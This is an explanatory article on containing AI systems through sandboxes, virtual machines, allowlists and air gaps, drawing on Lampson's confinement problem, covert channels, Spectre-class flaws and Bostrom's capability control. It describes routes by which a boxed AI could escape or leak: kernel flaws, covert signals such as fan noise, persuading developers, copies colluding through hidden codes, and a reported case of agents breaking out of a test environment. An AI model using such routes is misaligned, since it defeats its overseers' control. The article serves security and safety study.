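# AI boxing and air-gapping: whether isolation can contain a capable system

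## What boxing and air-gapping mean

AI boxing means running an AI system so that it can affect the outside world only through channels its operators choose. The EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, describes it as constructing the system's environment "so as to minimize its interaction with the outside world". Air-gapping is the strictest common version, in which the computer running the system has no wired or wireless network connection to anything outside. Both aim at containment, meaning that the system has no effects beyond the boundary except those its operators permit.

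The practice comes from computer security, where engineers have isolated untrusted programs and secret networks for decades, and from speculation about machines more intelligent than people. LessWrong, a forum that has hosted much of that speculation, divides the problem into whether the keepers can prevent the system from interacting with the world and whether they can prevent it from convincing them to let it out.

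### What each barrier still shares with the outside

The general term in computing is sandbox, a restricted environment, enforced by software, in which a program runs. Microsoft's *1.1 Glossary* defines it as a mechanism that limits a program to a set of privileges and actions, so that the program is less likely to damage its host system. Many different barriers fit that description, and a good way to compare them is by what the program inside still shares with everything outside.

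A container is an isolated group of programs that shares an operating-system kernel with its neighbours. The kernel is the core software that controls the hardware and allocates memory, files and network access. *NIST Guidance on Application Container Security* (Chandramouli, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2017), written for the US standards agency, explains that each application gets its own view of the operating system and can see and affect only itself. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system, including its own kernel, and it shares only physical hardware with other virtual machines. A program called a hypervisor divides that hardware among them. *What is a container vs a virtual machine*, a guide from the security firm SecureLayer7, describes container isolation as weaker because it depends on kernel settings that somebody has to get right, and recommends running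 containers inside virtual machines.

An allowlist is the list of outside services that an isolated system may contact. Because it restricts network traffic, operators can apply one to a container, a virtual machine or a separate computer. An air gap removes the network connection entirely. Operators disable or remove the wireless hardware and move data in and out on physical media such as USB drives. Commercial use of the term is looser. IBM's *What is an air gap?* lists "logical" and "cloud" air gaps alongside physical ones, and describes them as easier to keep up to date but less secure. A logical air gap uses software to block traffic over an existing connection, which makes it similar to a sandbox.

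| Barrier | Kernel | Hardware | Network | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Container | Shared | Shared | Whatever the keepers allow | Shared |
| Virtual machine | Own | Shared, through the hypervisor | Whatever the keepers allow | Shared |
| Separate computer with an allowlist | Own | Own | The listed services | Shared |
| Air-gapped computer | Own | Own | None | Shared |

The order is only a rough guide to safety. A container with no network access may well be safer than a virtual machine with open internet access. But the last column is the same in every row.

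Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026) point out in *AI Sandboxes* that AI researchers also use "sandbox" for simulators, digital twins (virtual models linked to a physical asset) and supervised trials. A simulator can be useful for observing how a robot policy fails, yet have no real barrier to contain a system. Readers can therefore learn little about containment from a developer's statement that it tested a system "in a sandbox" unless the developer also describes the boundary.

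### Two aims

People may box an AI system for two reasons. They may want to stop it from acting on the world, for example by sending messages, spending money or switching off machines. Or they may want to stop information from leaving the box, such as customer records, state secrets or the AI model's own files.

Conventional air-gapped networks can treat incoming and outgoing data very differently. Networks that hold classified material often let data in with few checks but check it strictly before letting it out, because their operators fear leaks. Some industrial plants do the reverse, letting readings out freely but strictly checking anything that comes in, because their operators fear a bad command reaching the machinery.

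An early proposal for handling dangerous technology was designed to keep physical objects in but let information out. Foresight Institute's *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse*, a text on nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules), describes a "sealed assembler lab" a few thousandths of a millimetre across. A wall one centimetre thick around a lab that small is like a wall kilometres thick around a person. A researcher could build anything inside, even something deliberately dangerous, and get only information out.

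Sealing in a tiny machine while letting information about it out is reasonable, because a report about the machine cannot do what the machine does. This is much less reasonable for an AI system, which acts through information. Its text can persuade a reader, and its code runs on whatever computer somebody puts it on. Anyone who wants to stop an AI from acting therefore has to restrict what it can tell people too. Preventing leaks and preventing actions still differ in degree, because a password is a few characters long and does its damage as soon as it leaves, whereas most actions also need some person or machine outside to respond.

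### Four routes out, followed through one coding agent

An agent is an AI model that uses tools to carry out a task, such as by running code or browsing. Suppose a company asks an agent to fix a bug in its billing program. Before it can run any tests, the agent has to install the packages the program depends on, which are pieces of code that other people publish in online registries. So the company puts the agent in a container and gives it an allowlist whose only entry is the package registry.

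The agent's programs constantly call on the host's kernel to open files and start processes. If the kernel mishandles one of those calls, or an administrator has left a setting too permissive, code inside the container may be able to act outside it, which Chandramouli and colleagues call "escape". They advise administrators to list the kernel calls each container is permitted to make and to block its access to sensitive system directories. A shorter list leaves fewer calls that could have an exploitable flaw, but it can't be empty, because a program needs kernel calls even to save a file. If the agent runs in a virtual machine instead, containment depends more on the hypervisor being free of flaws than on the shared kernel.

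The company allowed the connection to the registry so that the agent could download packages. But each request also sends information out, and each package brings in code written by a stranger. The registry has its own network connections, so if it is badly secured, the agent could reach other systems through it. An allowlist limits which systems the agent can contact but not what it exchanges with them, so containment can fail even when the barrier works as designed.

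Computers give off heat, sound, light and radio waves in patterns that depend on the work they are doing, so a system could send out information by varying its work. Programs on shared hardware can also signal to one another by causing measurable slowdowns. This is one kind of covert channel, a way of passing information through something that nobody meant to carry it. All of these signals need a receiver. An agent repairing billing software in a data centre is unlikely to get information out this way, because nobody nearby is listening. The risk matters more for air-gapped machines, where the easier routes are gone and the secrets may be valuable enough for someone to plant a receiver.

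An agent's work can leave the container through a person. When the agent finishes its fix, a developer reads the new code, approves it and installs it in the live billing system, outside the container, with access to every customer account. The container has not failed. Earlier in the day, the same developer may have read a message that the tests needed a package from a second site, and added that site to the allowlist. Both decisions can happen with a careful developer and an agent that isn't scheming. Safety depends on whether the developer can tell what the code will do, which gets harder as the agent's work gets longer and more expert.

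Each common defence deals with one of these routes and leaves others open. A virtual machine helps against kernel flaws but does nothing about the package registry. An air gap removes the registry connection, but then somebody has to carry the packages in by hand. A Faraday cage, a conductive enclosure that blocks radio waves, doesn't help if the developer installs bad code.

### Why a box always has openings

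The company could close the person's route by never looking at the agent's fix, but then it would have no fix. Any system worth running has an output, and the output is a channel. Narrowing it helps, though less than one might expect. A system that may answer only yes or no gives away one bit at a time, and twenty such answers are enough to pick out one message from 2²⁰, or about a million. (Designs that confine an AI to answering questions, known as oracles, start from this trade.)

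An isolated system also has to let things in. Hardware comes from a factory, technicians repair it, and software needs updates. IBM notes that physically air-gapped systems take significant effort to update because they are so isolated. Carrying updates in opens a path into the system, but putting them off lets known flaws accumulate, so an intruder who does get across finds an easier target than an ordinary networked computer. Similarly, a container is only as trustworthy as its image, the package of files it starts from, and the registry that supplies it. Chandramouli and colleagues describe how operators usually don't repair a running container, but destroy it and start a new one from an updated image.

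Singh and colleagues include residual risk in their definition of a sandbox, S = (U, E, B, C, M, I, A, R). U is the system under test, E the model of its environment, B the boundary, C the inputs the experimenter controls, M the monitoring, I the means of intervention, and A the preserved evidence. R is the residual risk, which covers whatever crosses the boundary outward despite the controls. On this view, an experimenter who reports that R is zero has probably missed some risk.

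### Where the AI version came from

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge credited the idea of confining a superhuman machine to Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986). Drexler had argued that people could safely examine and use the results of such machines by surrounding them with rules or physical barriers. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge replied that confinement is "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine being confined to their house, with limited data access to masters who think a million times more slowly. He thought that over some years of their own time, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free.

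At that ratio, five years for the prisoner take less than three minutes for the masters. The analogy shows how much longer the prisoner has to prepare, but it leaves out how little the masters can read in three minutes, perhaps a page or two. The argument also depends on the prisoner wanting to leave and on the masters acting on advice they cannot check. It is a plausible account of how a system might escape by persuading people, but it falls well short of showing that confinement fails in general. Vinge regarded mere speed as "weak superhumanity" and expected a qualitatively better mind to be much harder to confine.

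His objection to Drexler's rules also applies fairly well to boxes. He thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than an unrestricted one, and that competition would favour the unrestricted one.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave boxing its usual place in the theory. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) sets out methods of capability control, which restrict what an AI can do. The EA Forum contrasts them with motivation selection, which tries to restrict what the AI wants to do. There are four kinds of capability control, and John Danaher's summary of the chapter for IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, goes through them:

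- *Boxing* can be physical or informational. Physical containment takes away the means of acting directly, and Bostrom worries there about radio waves that a system might produce with its own circuits. Informational containment restricts what flows in and out, at the extreme to typed questions with yes-or-no answers.
- *Incentive methods* arrange the surroundings so that good behaviour pays. In one scheme the AI values secret reward tokens, the first worth 99% of all the utility it can ever have, the second 99% of what remains. If it believes that defecting carries at least a 2% risk of losing the next token and cooperating less than 1%, it cooperates.
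- *Stunting* limits the system's hardware, memory or data. Too much of it leaves an ordinary program, and too little leaves a system that can work around the handicap.
- *Tripwires* shut the project down when detectors pick up an escape attempt, when tests show an unexpected ability, or when monitoring finds suspicious changes in the system's internal processing.

These methods depend on one another. The reward tokens only work if the AI cannot seize them, so they need a secure store, which is a box around the tokens. The label "capability control" is also a little misleading for boxing, which changes the system's surroundings rather than its abilities. A later essay, *Option control*, separates the two by treating an agent's options as the product of its environment and its capabilities.

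Bostrom thought physical containment was simple but prone to subtle weaknesses and to giving its users a false sense of security, and he warned that some sponsors would not accept a less useful system. He also thought perfect isolation virtually impossible, because any contact with a human compromises it. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, adds that these methods seem only to stall a superintelligence while someone less careful builds an unconstrained one. This is a fair objection to boxing as a permanent solution, but it is weaker against a developer who only needs to contain a system during a test.

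Engineers rate a barrier against the attackers they expect, and a container's good record comes from holding against human intruders and ordinary malicious software. *Guillotine* (2025), a design for a hypervisor to hold powerful AI models, borrows existing techniques but argues that they are not enough, since a rogue AI might study the hypervisor itself. In 2026, agents run by OpenAI got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which made the concern less hypothetical. Whether a barrier that holds against people and ordinary programs also holds against a more capable system may well depend on the escape route. Even a very capable system cannot send a message down a cable that is not there, but AI systems can get better at finding flaws in a kernel and at winning over a developer.

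## The confinement problem in shared computers

In the early 1970s, a computer was usually an expensive machine that many people used at once, and someone who lacked a program could run somebody else's. Butler Lampson, a researcher at Xerox's Palo Alto laboratory, described a risk of this arrangement in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). He called the borrowed program the service and the party running it the customer. When the customer gives the service private data, the service may secretly pass that data to the program's owner.

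A service can also do its job badly, but then the customer has wrong outputs as evidence, whereas a leak generally leaves no sign. Lampson wanted a way to run any program so that it could not leak. He didn't require that the program still work, since a misbehaving service might halt when it tried something forbidden. His requirement covered even very clever programs, so it was already about as strict on secrecy as anything later asked of an AI box.

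### Seven leaks and the rules against them

Suppose a company runs its payroll through a borrowed tax program whose author wants to know the salaries. Lampson listed seven ways for such a program to leak them. It could store the salaries until its author next used it, write them to a file in the author's directory, put them in a temporary file the author can open, send them in a message to another program the author is running, or hide them in its bill. It could also use file locks, which stop one program from writing to a file while another is reading it. The tax program opens a file or leaves it closed, and the author's program detects which by trying to write to it. Finally, the tax program could switch between heavy calculation and heavy disk use while the author's program measures how fast the machine is running.

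He sorted these leaks into three classes:

- *Storage channels* use anything the operating system keeps that the service can write and an outsider can read. The files and messages belong here, and so do the locks.
- *Legitimate channels* are outputs the service has to have, such as the bill. If the bill can be any amount from $100.00 to $109.99, it has 1,000 possible values and can carry about ten bits of payroll data.
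- *Covert channels* were never meant to carry information. The tax program's effect on the speed of the machine is one.

Lampson's first rule is that a confined program must keep nothing from one use to the next, which stops the tax program from saving up salaries for its author. With that rule in place, *total isolation*, which forbids the program to call any other program, is enough to prevent leaks. But the tax program could not then even read a file, because that requires calling the operating system, and Lampson thought the isolation rule "quite impractical".

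*Transitivity* is a looser rule that lets a confined program call another program if the customer trusts that program or confines it too. If the tax program uses a currency converter the customer doesn't trust, the converter has to run under the same restrictions. The operating system can't run under those restrictions, so the customer has to trust it not to pass signals along, even by accident. Under this rule, the coding agent's package registry is a problem unless the company has good reason to trust it.

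*Masking* lets the customer decide what goes into two channels, the bill and the load on the machine. For the bill, the program's author publishes a price list, the customer works out the amount, and the author can refuse the job, much as companies already do with purchase orders. For the load, the customer specifies how much computing and disk use an outsider may observe. *Enforcement* then requires the operating system to hold the program to that pattern, if necessary by slowing it down or adding pointless disk reads.

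All of this depends on a complete list of channels. Lampson doubted that anyone would find a rigorous way to identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. His examples covered the full range he could think of, and he credited the two subtlest, the locks and the load, to a colleague. This kind of defence covers only the channels that its designers think of, which is a reason to worry about a confined program that is better at finding channels than they are.

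### Why covert channels are hard to close

Two programs on one machine compete for its processor, memory and disk, so each can detect what the other is doing. *Multics Technical Bulletin 696*, written for an early time-sharing system, gives a simple example in which one process fills a table that the whole system shares and another checks whether the table is full, all without any malfunction. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, a paper from the research institute SRI, describes covert channels as typically a side effect of trusted software working properly, so fixing bugs does not remove them.

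The operating system could give each process a fixed share of the table, but then one process may run out of room while another's share sits empty. Fixed shares of processor time and disk access have the same problem. Steven Lipner, replying to Lampson in 1975, considered giving each program a virtual clock that depended only on its own activity. He was unsure it could work, since users can also sense time from outside the machine. According to lecture notes from Purdue University, he concluded that storage and legitimate channels could be closed with little loss of efficiency, but that closing the covert channel seemed to impose an "unreasonable performance penalty".

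Adding noise is cheaper, but it only slows the channel. Lampson pointed out that a program can get information through reliably however small its effect on the system, provided the effect is not zero. Information theory shows how slowly. If a receiver reads each bit correctly with probability p, and errors are equally likely for zeros and ones, the most the channel can carry per observation is

C = 1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

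A receiver who is right half the time learns nothing. One who is right 51% of the time can get at most about 0.00029 bits per observation, or one bit from every 3,500 observations. A computer can make a thousand observations a second, and at that rate a 256-bit encryption key would leak in about 15 minutes. Adding noise slows the leak considerably but doesn't stop it. When the receiver is right only slightly more than half the time, the channel's capacity falls with the square of the receiver's advantage over chance, so cutting that advantage from one percentage point to half a point makes the key take four times as long to leak, about an hour.

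### The Orange Book's figures

The US Defense Department had to decide how much leakage to tolerate in computers that held secret material and also served people who were not cleared to see it. Its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), known as the Orange Book, set standards for these computers. Its section *A Guideline on Covert Channels* classes a channel of more than 100 bits a second as "high" bandwidth and accepts channels of under 1 bit a second in most applications. It also calls for developers to provide, where possible, a way to audit any channel that may exceed 0.1 bits a second.

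These are guidelines, and none of them comes from a calculation of harm. The stated reason for 100 bits a second is that many computer terminals ran at about that speed, and it seemed wrong to call a system "secure" if it leaked as fast as a common device could print. Slow channels are tolerated because the cost of narrowing them could be large. The table shows what the three rates mean for secrets of different sizes, using a terabyte to represent the files of a large AI model.

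| Rate | 256-bit key | 1,000-byte message | One terabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 bits a second | 2.6 seconds | 80 seconds | about 2,500 years |
| 1 bit a second | about 4 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | about 250,000 years |
| 1 bit in 10 seconds | 43 minutes | 22 hours | about 2.5 million years |

So even at the slowest rate, where the guideline no longer asks for an audit facility, a channel can leak a key in less than an hour and about 400,000 bytes, enough for a short novel, in a year. The figures also apply to each channel separately, so a program that found ten channels could use them all.

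Low bandwidth protects large files. A thief copying a one-terabyte file at 100 bits a second would have 0.04% of it after a year, and the operators would have had that year to notice. Auditing therefore matters, because it can supply some evidence of a leak that would otherwise leave none. A later government guide, in the collection *The Rainbow Books* hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, lists auditing as a separate measure alongside eliminating a channel and limiting its bandwidth.

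A key is short but valuable because it opens something larger. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) takes this to the extreme of a one-bit leak. Suppose a bank's confined program can leak only one bit about a loan applicant. An ordinary program has no reason to pick a damaging bit, and might send a meaningless fragment of the file. A program that can reason about consequences might instead send the answer to "will this person default?", which could do most of the damage of leaking the whole file.

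The receiver must already know which question the bit answers. Schroeder de Witt argues that sender and receiver may not need to agree on this beforehand if both can see that one fact about the applicant matters far more than the others. He concludes that a limit on bandwidth supports a limit on harm only if the sender does not choose strategically, the two sides lack the shared knowledge to settle on a harmful fact, or the channel carries less information than that fact contains. Ordinary bandwidth limits may well be enough to protect a terabyte of model weights, where the harm comes from having most of the file, but they do very little to protect a diagnosis or a yes-or-no answer about someone's security status.

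### Spectre and Meltdown

The Orange Book focused on channels in the operating system. In January 2018, researchers disclosed two attacks, Spectre and Meltdown, that exploited the processor beneath it.

Reading from main memory can take a processor hundreds of steps. To avoid waiting, it guesses which instructions will come next and starts on them early, a technique called speculative execution. If a guess is wrong, the processor throws the results away, but the discarded work leaves traces in the cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data. Another program can detect these traces by timing its own reads. Designers had assumed that throwing the results away made wrong guesses harmless. Kocher, Genkin and colleagues (2018), in *Spectre Attacks*, caused a processor to speculatively execute instructions that accessed a victim program's secrets, then recovered the secrets from the traces.

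Kocher and colleagues read the victim's entire memory this way. They also wrote a JavaScript program, of the kind a web page might carry, that got past the browser's sandbox and read data from the browser running it. The attack worked on Intel, AMD and ARM-based chips. They list the separation of one process from another and containers among the protections it undermined. Meltdown, a related flaw in Intel processors, let an ordinary program read the kernel's memory.

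In Lampson's account, the untrusted tax program already had the secret and was trying to send it out, whereas a program using Spectre starts without the secret and makes a non-malicious program on the same hardware leak it. A boxed AI system could in principle use this method to obtain something it was not supposed to know, such as a password, without an accomplice outside. It would still need some other channel to use the information or pass it on.

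These channels were also much faster than the ones the Orange Book addressed. In its discoverers' tests, Meltdown read memory at between 3.2 and 503 kibibytes a second, depending on the machine. At the top speed, reading a terabyte takes a little over three weeks. The table's figure of 2,500 years is therefore reassuring only to someone who has measured the channels on their own hardware and has some reason to think they have found the fast ones.

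Meltdown had a software fix. As *Measuring the Impact of Spectre and Meltdown* (2018) explains, operating systems used to save time by mapping the kernel's memory into every program's address space, and relied on permission flags to keep programs out. The fix gave the kernel a separate map, so the processor had to switch maps on every call to the kernel and again on return. Behrens (2022), in *Understanding and Improving the Performance of Mitigating Transient Execution Attacks*, measured how much the fixes for this family of attacks slowed programs down. On a test that makes heavy use of the Linux kernel, the overhead was over 30% on older processors and under 3% on newer ones, mostly because the newer ones no longer needed the slow fixes. For JavaScript in Firefox, it stayed at about 20%, because even the newest processors were still vulnerable to the attacks that made fixes necessary there.

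MIT's *Lecture 23* (2025), from a course on operating systems, notes that nobody is known to have used Meltdown in a real attack. That is some reassurance about past damage, but it matters less as evidence about isolation, because the guarantee had been false for years on machines whose owners relied on it. The lecture also mentions that AMD's chips had apparently never returned forbidden data to instructions run ahead of time, and that withholding the data probably slows a chip very little, so at least this flaw was not necessary for speed.

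Researchers have since found more holes of the same kind. In September 2025 a team at ETH Zurich disclosed VMScape, which let a virtual machine read memory belonging to the hypervisor that ran it. On one generation of AMD processors it leaked 32 bytes a second, including disk encryption keys, according to the abstract reprinted by Semiconductor Engineering (2025). At that speed, an attacker who has found a 256-bit key can read it in one second.

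Linux already had defences against Spectre, but they took effect when the processor switched from one program to another. In a post to the oss-security mailing list, the security developer Solar Designer (2025) quoted kernel documentation explaining that part of the hypervisor could run straight after the virtual machine paused, without such a switch. The new fix clears the processor's stored predictions before that part runs, and the researchers found that it adds very little overhead in common use. Xen, a hypervisor with a different design, was not affected. The safety of a virtual machine therefore depends partly on processor details that its operators mostly can't inspect.

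### Yampolskiy's version, and who is listening

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy applied Lampson's problem to AI in *Leakproofing the singularity* (Yampolskiy, 2011), published in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* in 2012. The paper takes up the philosopher David Chalmers's question of how to keep a superintelligent system from leaking out of its confinement. It defines an "Artificial Intelligence Confinement Problem", reviews earlier solutions and proposes a protocol for a more secure environment. It claims only that the protocol "might delay" harm while people benefit from the system. In a later essay, *The AI containment problem*, Yampolskiy called long-term secure confinement unlikely. He gave the example of an AI that uses its processor's cooling fan to send hidden signals in Morse code.

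Like any covert channel, the fan needs a receiver. In each of Lampson's seven leaks, the service's owner collects the data, by coming back for a file, checking for a temporary one, or running a second program at the right moment. Because the owner also supplied the service, the two can share a code. An AI system controlling a fan in a locked room has neither a receiver nor an agreed code, and a technician who hears the fan will probably think it is faulty. The signal is a route out only if a receiver can observe it, distinguish it from noise, decode it, and act on the message.

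For a single system on its own machine, that is a fairly strong reason to worry less about covert channels than the theory alone would suggest. The reason is weaker for air-gapped computers with secrets valuable enough to justify planting a receiver, and for AI agents that share a processor, because they could signal to one another through its cache.

Schroeder de Witt considers neighbouring agents. He cites experiments in which language models, without communicating, settled on the same obvious choice in coordination games, and early evidence that models can hide simple messages in ordinary text. He also cites cryptographic work showing that two parties can set up a hidden channel without agreeing on a secret key in advance, if their visible messages vary enough. He acknowledges that some of this evidence is preliminary, and how reliably agents find compatible codes seems to depend on repeated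 contact and shared materials. But copies of one model have the same training, which gives them a basis for a shared code. Hundreds of copies running on shared hardware are much closer to Lampson's situation than the lone machine with a fan is.

Better AI could also make better monitors, but Schroeder de Witt argues that a more capable monitor mainly helps to find and narrow channels, while more capable agents get better at choosing what to send through the channels that remain. This is plausible, but he does not test it. The problem also seems less worrying where operators can give each agent its own computer, with no network between them. This removes the shared cache and most of the other resources the agents could signal through. Separate computers cost more than a shared one, which is also why people shared computers in 1973.

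Separate hardware does not secure the legitimate channel, and Lampson's solution works poorly for AI systems. Masking works for a bill because the customer can calculate the right amount from a price list. Users cannot calculate the right answer to a question they needed an AI system to solve, or the exact wording of a program they asked it to write. They can at most check whether the output looks reasonable, and many different outputs would. The system also has a ready receiver, since the person who asked is waiting to read the answer. The guidelines for building AI containers by Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) accordingly list social engineering and cyberattacks from inside the container as threats alongside information leakage.

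## Security added after the design

There is good evidence from more than fifty years of computing that security is usually added late, to systems built for something else. Engineers often give this as the reason isolation fails. It is only part of the reason, because some barriers that were in the design from the start have also failed, and some late additions have worked well.

### When the locked room stopped working

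In the 1960s, the US military's main way of protecting a computer that held secrets was to lock it away. The Defense Science Board's *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970), usually called the Ware report after its chairman, Willis Ware, describes isolation as the traditional principle of computer security. Jobs ran in batches, one after another, and operators could erase or remove secret material between batches. Time-sharing ended this arrangement by letting many people run programs on one machine at once, some from distant terminals.

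The Ware report concluded that existing technology could protect a shared computer acceptably if every user had a security clearance and every terminal and cable was guarded, but not if there were uncleared users and unguarded terminals. Protection also became harder as users were able to do more. A user who can only choose from a few fixed queries is the easiest to contain, and one who can write and run any program, as an AI coding agent can, is the hardest.

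The task force noted that operating systems were already too large for anyone to test under every condition. It urged the Pentagon to influence designers to install security controls "before the fact".

### The case against patching

A panel of specialists soon gave the Air Force blunter advice. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported that unless designers build security into a system from the beginning, there is "little chance that it can be made secure by retrofit". Manufacturers sold mostly to businesses and assumed that nobody would attack the machine on purpose, so they designed their controls to contain accidents. A control that stops a program from accidentally overwriting another program's memory may not stop a programmer who looks for a way around it.

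The panel worried most about the "malicious user", someone with a legitimate account who can run programs. Earlier defences put a barrier around the computer and all its users and cleared everyone inside to the highest level, which ruled out an inside attacker by definition. A boxed AI system is also inside the barrier with permission to run code, but its operators have no equivalent of a security clearance for it.

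The usual way to improve a system was to hire a "tiger team" to break in and then fix whatever it found. Anderson objected that the fixes give no assurance about the flaws the team missed. If a team finds nothing, the system's security is simply unknown, since the team may not have been very good. (By 1972, no known team had failed to get in.)

Repeated testing and fixing can still leave flaws for an intruder to exploit. Suppose, for illustration, that a system has 50 exploitable flaws and each testing team has a 10% chance of finding any given one. After ten teams have tested the system and their findings have been fixed, each flaw has a 0.9¹⁰ chance of surviving, or about 35%, so around 17 remain, and an intruder needs only one. Real flaws also vary in how hard they are to find, and testers tend to find the easy ones. An AI box has to be built for an attacker more capable than its testers,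 who could find the harder flaws they missed.

Patching still makes an intruder's work harder, and the panel recommended some interim repairs to existing systems. But it objected to treating a patched system as secure.

### The reference monitor

The panel's alternative was a *reference monitor*, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, devices or other programs against a list of what it is allowed to do. The list can be laid out as a matrix A, with a row for each subject (a user or program) and a column for each object (a file, device or program). A subject s may use a right r, such as reading or writing, on an object o only if

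r ∈ A[s, o].

For the coding agent from the first section, the entry for the billing program's source code would contain "read" and "write", and the entry for the live customer accounts would be empty.

Anderson required the mechanism to be tamper-proof, to run on every reference, and to be small enough to analyse and test completely. The software part of such a mechanism is called a security kernel.

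Honeywell's GCOS III operating system shows how a system could fail these tests. The hardware checked that each user's program stayed within its own area of memory. But programs had to rely on the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with that check suspended. Counting the whole operating system as part of the monitor would make the monitor far too large to analyse completely, because the operating system had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions.

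In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder of MIT published eight design principles for protecting information in computers. *Complete mediation* and *economy of mechanism* correspond closely to the panel's demands for a check on every reference and for a small mechanism. Several others bear directly on boxing:

- *Fail-safe defaults* means refusing access unless a rule permits it. If an administrator forgets a rule, a user complains that something doesn't work, which is much better than a silent leak.
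- *Least privilege* gives each program only the rights its job needs, which limits the damage if it misbehaves.
- *Least common mechanism* keeps to a minimum whatever users share, because anything shared may carry information between them.
- *Psychological acceptability* asks for protection that people find easy to use correctly. A developer who has to fight the allowlist every day will probably end up making it too wide.

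A reference monitor has limits even when it works perfectly. Lampson's tax program signals by changing the speed of the machine, which involves no forbidden reference for the monitor to block. A monitor also cannot determine whether the code an agent is permitted to write is safe to install.

### Multics, a system designed for security

Adding security late is not the only reason systems fail. Multics, a time-sharing system conceived in 1965, had security as a primary goal from the beginning. Two Air Force officers, Paul Karger and Roger Schell, still broke into it and published the results in 1974. *Thirty Years Later* (Karger and Schell, 2002) reprints that evaluation with a commentary.

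The original study used less than half of one person's working time. Its goal was to find one weakness each in hardware, software and operating procedures, and it found at least one in all three.

A test program tried one of the processor's hardware protections every minute, for 1,100 hours in total. No component failed, but the program exposed a design error that made the processor skip its access check in certain rare cases. Honeywell said informally that the original design included the check, but a later maintenance change to MIT's machine broke it and was then copied to all the others.

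The software weaknesses resulted partly from a compromise. Multics separated its most trusted code from ordinary programs with concentric "rings" of privilege, but its processor had no hardware for rings, so software had to imitate them. A mistake in the code that checked requests between rings let an ordinary user reach protected data. The testers could then take on the identity of any user, including the security officer, and alter the records that should have exposed them. The next Multics processor had rings in hardware.

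They also tested the supply chain by planting a disabled trap door, a hidden way around the controls, in the copy of Multics that Honeywell used for development. Honeywell then delivered the trap door to the Pentagon as part of the product. The report contained a hint about it, but nobody found it until about a year after the report came out, when it returned an odd error during an audit at General Motors.

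The evaluation concluded that Multics was not secure enough for open use, but was significantly more secure than its contemporaries and safe enough where every user was cleared for at least Secret material. The Air Force and Honeywell then retrofitted stronger access controls, and in 1985 the improved system earned a B2 rating under the Orange Book. B2 was a fairly demanding grade, but below the A1 that a verified kernel was meant to reach. Karger and Schell credit the retrofit's success to the original structure of Multics, which gave engineers a sensible place to add the controls. The early design therefore helped mostly by making later repairs possible.

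### Why people keep retrofitting

The 1974 evaluation called for rebuilding Multics around a small security kernel, and a joint project with Honeywell, MIT and the MITRE Corporation began the work. In August 1976, Air Force Systems Command ordered an end to all Air Force computer security work, including this project. Karger and Schell describe the project as successful and inexpensive up to that point, but they are hardly neutral, since Schell had managed the programme that commissioned the Anderson report. Schell (1979) criticised the decision by imagining an enemy who tells his colleagues not to worry about the American security kernel because the Americans have stopped working on it.

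Commercial suppliers had their own reasons to put off security work. Honeywell at first declined to improve Multics, saying it was already secure enough. By 2002, according to Karger and Schell, most vendors would say that the market wouldn't pay for high assurance, while customers said that nobody had offered them a mainstream product that had it. These claims can both be true, because buyers can see a product's features, speed and price but not how many flaws have been removed. A vendor who spends two years removing flaws therefore has trouble charging for the work and may lose customers to a rival who released earlier.

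Once customers have built programs on a system, stricter rules are hard to add because those programs must keep working. IBM's OS/360 let one of its own maintenance tools bypass the normal checks, and closing such a path disables whatever depends on it. Programming languages also persist because existing programs depend on them. Multics was written mostly in PL/I, which makes programmers state the maximum length of a piece of text, so it was difficult to write past the end by accident. Later systems relied heavily on C, where avoiding that mistake takes constant care.

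Including security controls by default can help with compatibility. Honeywell shipped the Multics improvements to every customer, so application developers had to make their programs work with them. Other manufacturers sold similar controls as an option, and many developers never learned the option existed.

The harm from a breach may also fall on someone who had no say in the design. If an agent gets out of a sandbox and damages a third company's systems, the sandbox's maker loses little unless a contract or a court makes it pay. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the Air Force was paying for its own weak isolation. It had to run separate computers for different levels of secrecy, at an extra cost that the Anderson panel put at up to $100 million a year, and it cancelled the work anyway.

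### Containers and small virtual machines

Containers are a good modern example of retrofitted isolation. The Linux kernel was built to let many programs share one set of files, devices and services. From 2002 onwards, its developers gradually added "namespaces", each of which gives a group of programs its own view of one kind of resource, such as the file system or the network. Any resource without a namespace stayed visible to every program. A virtual machine is much closer to a fail-safe default, because its guest can access only the hardware that somebody has chosen to simulate.

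*AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) compares five products for running AI-written code. Three use microVMs, which are small virtual machines with few simulated devices. Daytona uses ordinary containers run by a program called runc. gVisor puts a substitute kernel, which handles most requests itself, between the program and the real kernel.

They ran all five on one server with default settings. They looked for 28 details of the host machine that a program inside might be able to read, and 14 features, mostly in the kernel, that past attacks had used. They also counted the flaws published for each underlying engine in the 24 months to May 2026.

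| Product | Type | Host details leaked (of 28) | Risky features reachable (of 14) | Published flaws | Flaws that could allow escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | MicroVM | 0 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| microsandbox | MicroVM | 0 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Arrakis | MicroVM | 1 | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| gVisor | Substitute kernel | 2 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Daytona | Container | 10 | 11 | 4 | 4 |

The leaks fit the retrofit explanation best. Code in the Daytona container could read the host's kernel version, memory size and disk serial numbers because nothing hid them. runc's record of flaws also fits this explanation. Of the 16 flaws ever published for it, 13 allowed some kind of escape. Three published together in November 2025 and at least three earlier ones involved the same sort of mistake in setting up a container's view of the file system. Developers had fixed individual holes while the design kept producing more,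 much as the Anderson panel would have expected.

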